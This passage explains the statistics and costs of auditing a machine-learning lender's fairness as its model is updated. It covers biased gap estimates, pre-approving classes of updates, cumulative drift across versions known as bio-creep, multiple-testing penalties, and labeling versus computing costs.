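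The table uses a standard interval method. Another common method gave more verdicts from the same data, with intervals of exactly the same width. At 1,250 people per period, correct verdicts on the true positive rate gap rose from 78 to 376 out of 2,000, but wrong ones rose from 3 to 43. Thirteen of the 43 were verdicts of a reduction that had not happened. About one conclusive verdict in ten was wrong, compared with one in 27 before. The most cautious method, which guarantees that at least 95% of intervals contain the true change, gave no verdict at this sample size for any model that had changed. An auditor can therefore get more verdicts by choosing a different interval method, so the choice needs a justification.

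Part of the problem is that the audit measures the size of a gap but not its direction. Even a fair model usually shows some gap in a sample by chance, and the audit counts that gap as positive whichever group it favors. With 500 repayers per group and 80% approved, a fair model would show an average gap of 2 percentage points. In one of Ceross and Zhu's examples, with samples of 500 people from one group and 2,000 from the other, the frozen model is fair and the updated one has a gap of 5 points. The audit overstates the frozen model's gap by 2 points and the updated model's by almost nothing, so on average it finds an increase of 3 points instead of 5.

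Averaging over ten periods narrows the interval but does not remove this bias. In this example, only 12% of the intervals contained the true change, although 58% of the audits correctly detected an increase and none reached a false conclusion.

Pairing can also increase the variance. If the old version favours group A by 15 points and the new one favours group B by 10, the chance errors in the two gaps add up instead of cancelling. In Ceross and Zhu's simulations, pairing roughly halved the variance when both gaps favoured the same group and raised it by half when they favoured different groups. Keeping the sign of each gap avoids both this increase and the bias.

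An update can also narrow the gap between two groups while raising the error rate for one of them. Ceross and Zhu replayed regular updates of an employment model on US census records from 29 states. When every record counted equally, updating narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Black and white people by 0.7 percentage points on average, but the rate for Black people rose by 0.6 points. When they weighted each record by the number of people it represents, updating widened the gap by 0.5 points. They recommend that auditors report each group's rates under both versions of the model, state which population the result describes, and set the margin before seeing the results.

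Their simulations used only logistic regression, so the percentages will differ for other models.

### Approving updates in advance

*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) considers whether an auditor could approve many possible updates at once. The model's owner gives the auditor a sample of the current model's decisions and names a family of models it may switch to, such as random forests. The auditor looks for the models in that family whose demographic parity gap is within a tolerance ε of the current model's, a subset called the prospect class. The owner could then switch to any model in it without changing the gap by more than ε.

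They prove that for a family of M models and a probability δ of failure, finding one such model takes a sample of the order of

(18/ε²) × ln(8M/δ)

Taken at face value, with ε and δ both at 0.05, the formula gives about 86,000 people for a thousand models and 136,000 for a million, so considering a thousand times as many models takes only 58% more data. Both numbers are far above the 500 people per group that gave a 5-point margin for one finished model. The formula covers the worst case, so an actual audit might need fewer.

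Most real families are infinite, and for these the sample size depends on how flexible the family is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of people that the family can sort into approved and refused in every possible way. Ajarra and Basu define a smaller number, the SP dimension, which ignores differences between sortings that treat the two groups alike. They prove that the sample size must be at least proportional to the SP dimension divided by ε². A family with infinite VC dimension cannot be audited in advance.

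They conclude that auditing takes less information than learning a model. But the saving is very small for realistic models. For linear classifiers with two features, the SP dimension is 2.3 and the VC dimension is 3. For our lender's classifier with 16 features, their formula gives an SP dimension of at most 16.99, compared with a VC dimension of 17.

These limits matter only before the lender chooses an update. Once it has built a new version, it can run that version on a sample of applicants and measure the gap directly, however flexible the model is. Measuring demographic parity doesn't require knowing which applicants repaid.

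Advance approval means only that an update preserves the audited gap. An unfair gap therefore stays unfair, and the equal opportunity gap can still change. The guarantee covers only the population in the audit, so it may no longer hold if that population drifts.

Ajarra and Basu tested the method on the COMPAS and student-grade data, starting from a logistic regression and allowing a switch to a small neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 people, the error in the estimated gap was 2.3 points on COMPAS and 0.8 points on the student data. They write that the error was consistently below a tolerance of 0.5 points, but their results table contradicts this.

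### What frequent updates cost to audit

A model can pass every test and still get worse over a series of updates. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials. If the lender lets each monthly update widen the gap by up to one point over the previous version, the gap could grow by 12 points in a year without failing a test. Also comparing each version with a fixed reference model would limit the total. In simulations of predictive accuracy, simple approval rules regularly allowed bio-creep. Rules that limited the rate of bad approvals over the whole series reduced bio-creep and still approved most of the useful updates.

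More tests also mean more false alarms. Twelve independent tests a year, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Keeping that yearly chance at 5% requires stricter tests, each of which needs about 2.1 times as many people for the same margin.

The lender can't save much by reusing one test set for every version, because developers learn from each result and start to fit their models to the test. Renggli and colleagues calculate that checking 32 versions' accuracy to within one percentage point takes about 63,000 labeled examples if the developers never see the results and about 157,000 if they do.

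Labeling data to audit each update can cost far more than the computing. Renggli and colleagues' 2,188 labels take about three hours at five seconds each. At the hourly rate Hu and colleagues used for London engineers, this labeling costs about $200 per version, or $72,000 a year for daily updates. In Hu and colleagues' study, computing for daily retraining cost $1,114 a year.

The same thing happens in our lender's ledger if cheaper computing leads it to update more often.

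| Yearly cost | Full retraining every quarter | Cheap update every month |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $16,000 | $4,800 |
| Everything else | $24,000 | $72,000 |
| **Total** | **$40,000** | **$76,800** |

The lender cuts its computing bill by 70%, but its total cost nearly doubles. The extra updates are worth it only if they prevent mistakes that would cost at least $36,800 a year, or about three points of accuracy at $1,000 a month per point. The $1,200 for validation in the ledger probably doesn't pay for a fairness test with enough people in group B.

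The lender could update every month but validate only once a quarter, comparing the current version with the last one that passed. That would save $9,600 a year. But a harmful update could stay in use for up to three months, and the quarterly test would need more people because three updates together change more decisions than one.
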